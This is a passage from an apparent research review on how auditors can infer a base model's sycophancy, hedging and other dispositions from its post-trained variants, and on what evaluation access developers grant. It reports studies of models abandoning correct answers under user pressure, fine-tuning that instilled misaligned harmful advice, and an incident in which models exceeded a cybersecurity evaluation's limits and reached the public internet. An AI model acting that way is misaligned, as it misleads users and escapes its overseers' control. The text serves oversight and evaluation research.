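The same auditor would have been wrong about bare objections. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more readily than its base, and the bases mostly kept theirs. Chen and colleagues' work suggests why yielding to objections and yielding to stated opinions could have developed differently. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two behaviours shared only four of their ten strongest early heads. They didn't look for the objection heads in the base model.

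Huang and Cai did find capitulation in most of their base models. Their disagreement with Yao and colleagues probably comes partly from method, since Huang and Cai planted the first answer, while Yao and colleagues' models generated their own. Huang and Cai's main score also uses a stated opinion, which gives the model an answer to switch to.

### Four recipes on one Llama base

A conversation partner can affect a model in ways other than sycophancy. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model reply to a post on a simulated forum and a second model reply to both the post and the first reply. They detected hedging by searching the last paragraph for 18 phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think".

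Their main experiment used four variants of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's Instruct model, two stages of Tülu 3, and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The 16 pairings, with 100,000 posts each, produced 1.6 million exchanges. The table shows the percentage of second replies that hedged.

| Author of the first reply | Instruct replies | Tülu 3 (DPO) replies | Tülu 3 (after RL) replies | R1-Distill replies |
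|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 (DPO) | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 (after RL) | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

R1-Distill hedged in 34 per cent of its replies to another copy of itself and in 16 per cent of its replies to Tülu 3. The gap, 18.22 points before rounding, is larger than any hedging gap the team found in second replies between four models from different families.

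In this experiment, an auditor's answer would depend on which variant was available. Averaged over the four partners, Instruct hedged in 37 per cent of its replies and R1-Distill in about 22 per cent. If one auditor took Instruct's rate as the base's and another took R1-Distill's, their answers would differ by about 16 points. Zhang and colleagues never tested the Llama base, so we can't tell whether either answer would be right.

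The detector is also rough. Its agreement with a language model judge was 0.38 on this set, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In first replies, the largest gap between recipes was 76.5 points over the whole text but 19.5 in the last paragraph. The largest reported gap between families was 23.4 points. The paper's title is therefore a fair description of second replies but less clearly true of first ones.

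Most of the variety comes from R1-Distill. The researchers compared groups of three models by how differently they hedged, challenged and corrected in first replies, using a measure that is 0 when the models behave identically. Instruct, Tülu 3 and R1-Distill scored 0.251. Replacing R1-Distill with the later stage of Tülu 3 lowered the score to 0.005, well below the 0.034 for three models from different families. The agreement among the three similar variants may therefore be another shared shift, and an auditor shouldn't take it as evidence about the base.

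### A survey test with mostly unclear changes

Post-training doesn't always have a detectable effect. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know how groups of Americans differ in their opinions. From US survey data, they selected 141 cases in which two groups clearly gave different answers, such as people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often. They asked each model to answer as a member of each group and checked whether its answers differed in the right direction. Guessing would be right half the time, and using one half of the human respondents' answers to predict the differences in the other half was right 95 per cent of the time.

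| Model family | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 53.5 | 69.5 | +16.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.5 | 61.0 | +7.4 |
| Mistral | 62.8 | 67.4 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.8 | 67.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3 | 69.9 | 69.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.8 | 61.0 | −1.8 |
| Olmo 3 | 60.3 | 56.7 | −3.5 |

Only the change in Llama 3.1 is statistically clear, with a corrected interval of 3.9 to 30.1 points. The other six are unresolved and could still be real changes. Tülu 3's interval, for example, runs from −1.1 to 17.1.

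An auditor who used each post-trained score as the estimate for its base would have been wrong by 5.3 points on average, on scores that all lie between 53 and 70. Using the average post-trained score, 64.6, for every base gives an average error of 5.2, so knowing which variant came from which base did not help. The clearest example is Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which both score 69.5 after post-training, although one had the lowest base score in the table and the other the highest.

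Zhou and colleagues found larger changes in how strongly models respond to a description of a person. In a separate test with 57 attributes, such as age or attitude to risk, the attributes' average effect on a model's answers after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times what it was in the base model. The effects generally kept their direction, so here too an auditor could infer the direction more safely than the strength.

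Sharing a base model didn't make the changes in strength predictable either. The researchers described each change by a set of multipliers, one for each combination of attribute and task. Multipliers learned from Meta's Instruct model predicted Tülu 3's changes no better than a single multiplier for all combinations, and the same was true when multipliers learned from Tülu 3 were used to predict the Instruct model's changes.

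Post-training also made the answers too confident for predicting survey results. Before any correction, the base model matched the human percentages better than its post-trained version in seven of eight model families, as expected from the narrowed output distributions. Rescaling each model's confidence by a single number almost removed this gap. Rescaling couldn't correct the direction of a difference between groups, because it doesn't change their order.

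### The same test in different formats

Gupta and colleagues showed in two papers that the prompt format can reverse a comparison between a base model and a chat model. A chat template is the fixed layout of markers that a developer uses for conversations in post-training. A base model may never have been trained on that layout, and a chat model may behave unusually without it. If each model gets the format that suits it, the comparison varies the prompt as well as the weights.

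Huang and Cai mainly used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for every checkpoint, and repeated many tests with each lineage's chat template. These are the Olmo 3 7B scores for capitulation on factual claims:

| | Plain labels | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39 | 26 |
| Instruct | 50 | 49 |
| Apparent effect of post-training | +11 | +23 |

The format hardly affects the Instruct model, but it changes the base model's score enough to double the apparent effect of post-training. In the Llama 3.1 8B base, the template has the opposite effect, raising the score from 6 to 13. An auditor who wants a single base rate therefore has to choose a format first, and can't tell from the variants which one is right.

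The format has an even greater effect on which questions a base gives way to pressure on. Huang and Cai correlated each model's pattern under plain labels with its pattern under the chat template. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96 for 11 of 17 released models, but ranged from −0.01 to 0.89 for the bases. The encouraging result for the RL-Zero variants is also weaker with the chat template, where the base's response to pressure removed 5 to 76 per cent of the remaining error, compared with 33 to 94 per cent with plain labels.

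Sometimes a base model can't do the test at all. Huang and Cai marked checkpoints that couldn't tell clearly wrong actions from clearly acceptable ones. Early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed this check with the chat template, so the jump at the start of midtraining appears only with plain labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared training stages in SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The base models agreed least with users' opinions, but some of their responses were malformed. In another test, the base models abandoned correct answers at high rates, and the supervised checkpoints did so less often. Supervised fine-tuning seems to increase or reduce sycophancy in these families, depending on the test.

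The wording of a prompt can also favour one model. Chen and colleagues normally used the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)", but they doubted that a base model would reliably take "I" to mean the user, since that convention comes from post-training. For the comparison with the base, they gave both models the sentence "The answer is (B)" instead. They still used the chat template for Instruct and plain text for the base, so the format could account for some of the difference in the heads' strength. The new sentence also isn't obviously anyone's opinion, so a base model that repeats the answer may be continuing a text that has already stated it rather than deferring to a user.

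Testing both models in both formats at least separates the effect of format from the effect of training. The reversal between the two sizes of Llama remains in this comparison. With the chat template, the 8B base scores 13 for capitulation on factual claims and its variants average 30, while the 70B base scores 23 and its variants average 17.

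## What outside evaluators are given, and what a missing base model costs them

Researchers could test the Llama and Olmo base models in two prompt formats because those models are public. Anyone with a base model can also compare its internal activity with that of a fine-tuned version, which can reveal what the fine-tuning taught even when the model's answers show little of it. Outside evaluators of commercial models often can't do either.

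### Reading what fine-tuning added

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a layer halfway through the network, they calculated

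δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

for each of the first five tokens, where h is the activation, and averaged each difference over all the samples. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular text and keeps whatever the fine-tuning added everywhere.

The researchers made δ readable in two main ways. With Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt that makes it repeat a word, replaced its activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ, and recorded which tokens it predicted. With steering, they added δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. The tokens from its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started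 writing about coffee for cat lovers.

They studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, which also made them misbehave more widely. Another six had learned to play a game in which they hide a word, and the last model was the cat lover.

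An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the answer had the general subject right, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more (%) | Grade of 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
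| Prompting alone, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

The gap between 91 and 39 per cent measures the value of seeing inside the two models. It doesn't measure the effect of lacking the original, because the prompting agent had the original too and put each of its questions to both models.

Another comparison in the paper gives a better idea of what evaluators lose without the base model. The researchers applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned model's average activations without subtracting anything. With the subtraction, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens at each model's best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, compared with far fewer without it. In at least one exception, a version of Gemma 3 1B, the trace was so strong that the activations alone revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

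### How far the result carries over to real releases

Minder and colleagues warn that these traces are artificially strong because, they think, the models overfitted. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text.

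Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace. With one web document for every fine-tuning document, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. But a weak trace doesn't have to mean a weak disposition. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice training, the trace shrank but the misaligned behaviour persisted.

Ordinary post-training is much more varied than any of this. The researchers compared three public bases with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, came from seven Chinese tokens at a single position, mostly generic phrases such as "under the condition". So an auditor who obtained the base of a typical commercial model would probably learn little about the model's post-training from this method, and would do better to test the base's behaviour directly.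 The method is most useful when narrow training was added late.

### Why another variant can't replace the base

Minder and colleagues use "base" to mean the model that fine-tuning started from, which for these models was usually a chat model. They tested one substitute, using the pretrained base in place of the chat model, on five false facts in each of two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly, so a pretrained base can replace a missing chat model if the later training is narrow enough. An auditor of gpt-oss is instead missing the pretrained base, and the paper doesn't test a substitute for that.

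The obvious candidate is another variant of the same base. Write h₀ for the base's average activation, c for the part of the change that all variants share, and uᵢ for the rest of variant *i*'s change. Then

h₁ − h₂ = (h₀ + c + u₁) − (h₀ + c + u₂) = u₁ − u₂.

Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another exactly cancels their common base and any change they share. Suppose a company makes a medical assistant and a legal assistant from one unpublished base, and trains both to recommend its own products. Subtracting one from the other might produce tokens about medicine and law, but the effect of the product training would cancel if it changed both models in the same way. Subtracting the base from the medical assistant would leave c + u₁, where c is the shared change, which includes the product training, and u₁ is the change specific to the medical assistant.

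The remaining differences are only relative. If u₁ − u₂ points towards medicine, the auditor can't tell whether the first assistant moved towards medicine or the second moved away from it.

Subtraction between released models works well for a narrower question. Subtracting gpt-oss from gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, isolates what the extra training added.

### What the European Code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it can show that they meet those duties. The European Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

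Signatories to the Code must have independent external evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, or the company searched early and still couldn't find qualified evaluators. Evaluators should get "adequate access", including, as appropriate, "model activations, gradients, logits" and the model's written reasoning. They should also get relevant training data where the risk and the method call for it, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

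After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also provide the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" for the risk in question, and the Code's example is "the helpful-only model version, if it exists". Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

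None of these provisions mentions the base model. An evaluator could argue that the base model is the version with the fewest mitigations, since nobody has trained it to refuse. But the company could supply a helpful-only model instead, because that is the Code's own example. The words "if it exists" also suggest that the company needn't make one.

The Code covers dispositions, which it calls propensities, but mainly as sources of four risks: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A tendency to deceive comes under loss of control. Everyday flattery probably comes under none of the four, so an auditor who wants to trace it to pretraining has a weaker claim to access.

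### Proposed levels of access and assurance

"Adequate" and "appropriate" are vague. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to be more precise by defining three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Fine-tune on any data; see log probabilities; change how the model samples | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards any objective |
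| Training data | Topics included and excluded; subjects covered in fine-tuning | No more than Level 1 | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels mostly rank how deeply an evaluator can examine a model. A company could provide or withhold the base model at any level. Charnock and colleagues use "checkpoints" to mean versions from various points in training, so one from the end of pretraining would fit under Level 1. But they don't specify which points, so a company could offer only late ones. They also infer the requirement for checkpoints from the Code's wording about versions with the fewest mitigations, and a company could dispute that inference.

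Deeper access to a base model would allow more kinds of tests. Level 1 access is enough to measure an expressed disposition. With Level 2, evaluators could also use log probabilities to find how likely the base is to give particular short answers, and fine-tune it to expose latent dispositions. Comparing activations requires Level 3 access to both the base and the released model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies at four levels of assurance. It gives its own loose estimates of the costs.

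| Level | Length | Access to models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several checkpoints and variants, with logits | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the internals of key systems, and parts of the training data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data | Several million dollars a year |
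| 4, very high | Continuous | As above, with checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year |

Level 3 would solve the auditor's problem, because full access to all models would have to include the base. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider Levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At those levels, the auditor again depends on which checkpoints the company provides.

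The same paper gives a good reason to ask for the base model. It warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Developers keep many checkpoints, internal research models and customer-specific versions. A base model is the starting point for whatever the company trains next, so a tendency that post-training suppressed in one product may return in another.

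### What companies have granted

In practice, evaluators have had much less. Charnock and colleagues reviewed the public record in January 2026 and found that no outside evaluator had yet tried the white-box methods in their Level 3 on a closed model. No frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Companies had sometimes allowed fine-tuning or shown log probabilities, but none appeared to have disclosed more about training data than Level 1 requires. Companies don't publish all the access they grant, so some evaluators may have had more.

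OpenAI reports that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested for risks including scheming, deception and subversion of oversight. An auditor might want to trace such dispositions back to pretraining. However, an early checkpoint of a model about to launch may already have had most of its post-training, so evaluators who test one aren't necessarily testing a base model.

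In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot programme as apparently much more restrictive. An employee working on post-training would normally be able to query the base model, so access at that level could have made much of the inference from fine-tuned variants unnecessary.

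OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had identified recent cases in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the public internet. Both incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face and involved unusual conditions with reduced safeguards. According to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*, OpenAI is revising the scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping conditions and escalation of high-risk tests.

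These changes concern how to contain a model during a test, not which versions evaluators should see, and they shouldn't make base models harder to obtain. The incidents involved models that could act on other computers. An auditor who measures how often a base model completes a dialogue with flattery needs only the text the model generates, so the company can run it without tools or an internet connection.

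### Why developers hold back

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say many providers are reluctant to give outsiders access because it conflicts with security. Charnock and colleagues give more specific reasons. Evaluators could leak trade secrets, or carry what they learn at one company to another. Log probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

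A base model raises some of these concerns more sharply. It hasn't learned to refuse requests, and Microsoft cited the unwanted things Phi-4's base model might write as a reason for not releasing it. A base model may also reproduce passages of its training data, which its developer may want to keep secret.

Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts on an interface that never exposes the weights, log their activity, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Evaluators can work with the most sensitive material in a supervised room on the company's premises. The company can reduce the workload by making one staff member the contact for all evaluators. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines such protections for evaluations of a model's internals.

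Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could let an evaluator test a company's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the company seeing the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

A simpler option for a base model is for the auditor to write the prompts and the developer to run them, so that only the completions, or even just the rates, leave the company. Rates alone reveal almost nothing about the architecture and are no use for planning an attack. This would take far less time than a 20-day evaluation.

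Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust the developer's results. A company could run the wrong checkpoint, or try several formats and report only the best result. The auditor can reduce this risk by fixing the format and scoring in advance, then repeating a random part of the test under supervision. Evaluators already rely on weaker assurances. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

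### Which grants would settle the base rate

Three fine-tuned variants that show a behaviour in 30, 34 and 32 per cent of trials fit a rate of 60 per cent in the base model as well as one of 32 per cent. Fifty completions from the base model would normally be enough to tell which is right, because the two rates are 28 percentage points apart and the standard error of a rate measured on 50 independent trials is about 7 points.

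Other grants vary a lot in what they would settle:

| What the developer grants | Expressed disposition of the base | Latent disposition of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the base | Settled for the prompts tested | Not settled |
| Fine-tuning of the base | Settled for the prompts tested | Settled for the training tried |
| Base results on prompts drawn at random | Settled, within sampling error | Not settled |
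| Base results on prompts the developer chose | Settled for those prompts only | Not settled |
| Documentation of the variants' training | Not settled | Not settled |
| A helpful-only model | Not settled | Not settled |

A base model is still difficult to test when an auditor can query it. The auditor has to choose and report a prompt format, and needs to know whether the checkpoint comes from before or after midtraining.

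A few measurements of the base model can serve as an anchor, a known value that lets evaluators work out the unknown shift. All variants of a base share the same base rate, so measuring it once gives the size of the change in every variant, including those the company hasn't made yet. The measurement also stays valid for as long as the company keeps building on that base, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about a deployed system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company updates it.

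An anchor for one behaviour is of little use for estimating another. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning hardly changed MMLU-Pro scores but greatly raised IFEval scores, so an anchor for MMLU-Pro would have been badly misleading about IFEval.

Who chooses the prompts matters more than how many there are. If the auditor defines a class of prompts and draws 400 of them at random, the base model's rate on those 400 will normally be within 5 percentage points of its rate on the whole class, however irregularly post-training changed the answers. If the developer picks the prompts, even thousands of results may not represent the class. For example, Microsoft chose to report that Phi-4's base model scores higher than the finished model on SimpleQA. That result is informative about short factual questions, but not about flattery or deception.

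The auditor could try to get a more precise estimate from a small sample by using the variants' answers to predict the base model's. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of ρ across prompts, this multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 reduces the error by more than half, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 5 per cent. Huang and Cai's results on which questions make a model give way suggest that the correlation for sycophancy would often be low.

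Documentation can also show which checkpoint the variants share, whether they had the same safety training, and whether the company adjusted that training after seeing the model's faults. It could supply the numbers that some recovery methods need, such as the penalties used in preference training. But evaluators can't infer the training's effect from a description alone, because Tice and colleagues found that the same recipe moved different base models in opposite directions.

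Evaluators granted extra access are most likely to get a helpful-only model, and it's easy to overestimate how much it reveals about the base model. Suppose it shows the behaviour in 45 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for the released variants. If the models differ only in their safety training, that training lowered the rate by 13 points. The base model's rate could still be 60 per cent, with instruction training responsible for a further 15-point fall, or it could be 45 or 30. The helpful-only model is also fine-tuned, so to infer the base model's rate, the auditor would need to know how that fine-tuning changed it.

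How a company makes the helpful-only model also affects what a comparison with the finished model shows. If the company starts from the base model and leaves out the refusal training, the comparison isolates the effect of that training fairly well. If it instead trains the refusals out of the finished model, the comparison mainly shows the effect of removing them.

Auditors need the most access to measure latent dispositions. They have to fine-tune the base model, or have the developer do it, with a known recipe that has also been used on public base models. The results would fill the missing cells in a crossed experiment like Itzhak and colleagues' and show how this base model responds to training compared with others.

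### What an auditor can report without the base

An auditor who gets none of this can still confidently report the variants' own rates and the gaps between them. Any claim about the base model requires an assumption about the shared shift, and the auditor should state that assumption next to the result.

The plainest way to do this is to give a range. If the shared shift lies between *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *s*₁ the lower, the base rate lies between

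observed rate − *s*₂ and observed rate − *s*₁.

With no limits on the shift, the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the variants provide no information about it. The auditor can narrow this range by looking at how far similar training has shifted public base models' rates on the same test. If the behaviour were the misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured, their four shifts, from −23.9 to +4.0 percentage points, would give a base rate between 28 and 56 per cent. That range includes one of the example's two candidates, 32 per cent, but excludes the other, 60 per cent.

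Such a range is less safe than it looks. If the auditor's model is like a random draw from the same population as *n* reference models, the range of their shifts will contain its shift with probability

(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With four reference models, the chance that a new model's shift falls within the range of theirs is 60 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 39 reference models. Huang and Cai's 29 lineages would give about 93 per cent if they were independent, but several share a base. An unpublished base may also not be a random draw, because companies may be more likely to withhold a base that behaves badly and then train its variants harder. The true shift would then be larger than the public ones suggest. Measurement error in the variants' rates widens the range further.

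The wording of the findings matters too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit assumptions and the conditions under which they hold. One of their sample conclusions begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". For the three variants, an auditor might write:

- On these prompts, the second variant showed the behaviour 4 points more often than the first.
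- The three variants averaged 32 per cent. This reflects pretraining and post-training together.
- If post-training changed the rate by no more than it did in four public comparisons, the base rate is between 28 and 56 per cent.
- The company declined to provide the base model or any results from it.

The auditor couldn't responsibly write that pretraining caused the behaviour or that safety training removed it. A low rate of the behaviour in every variant also wouldn't show that the base model had a low rate.

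Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw adverse inferences, as they do in other fields. A refusal isn't evidence of how often the base model shows a given behavior, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep base models private. But if a company claims that careful selection of its pretraining data left the model with no tendency to deceive, and won't let anyone test the base model, the auditor can report that claim as unverified.
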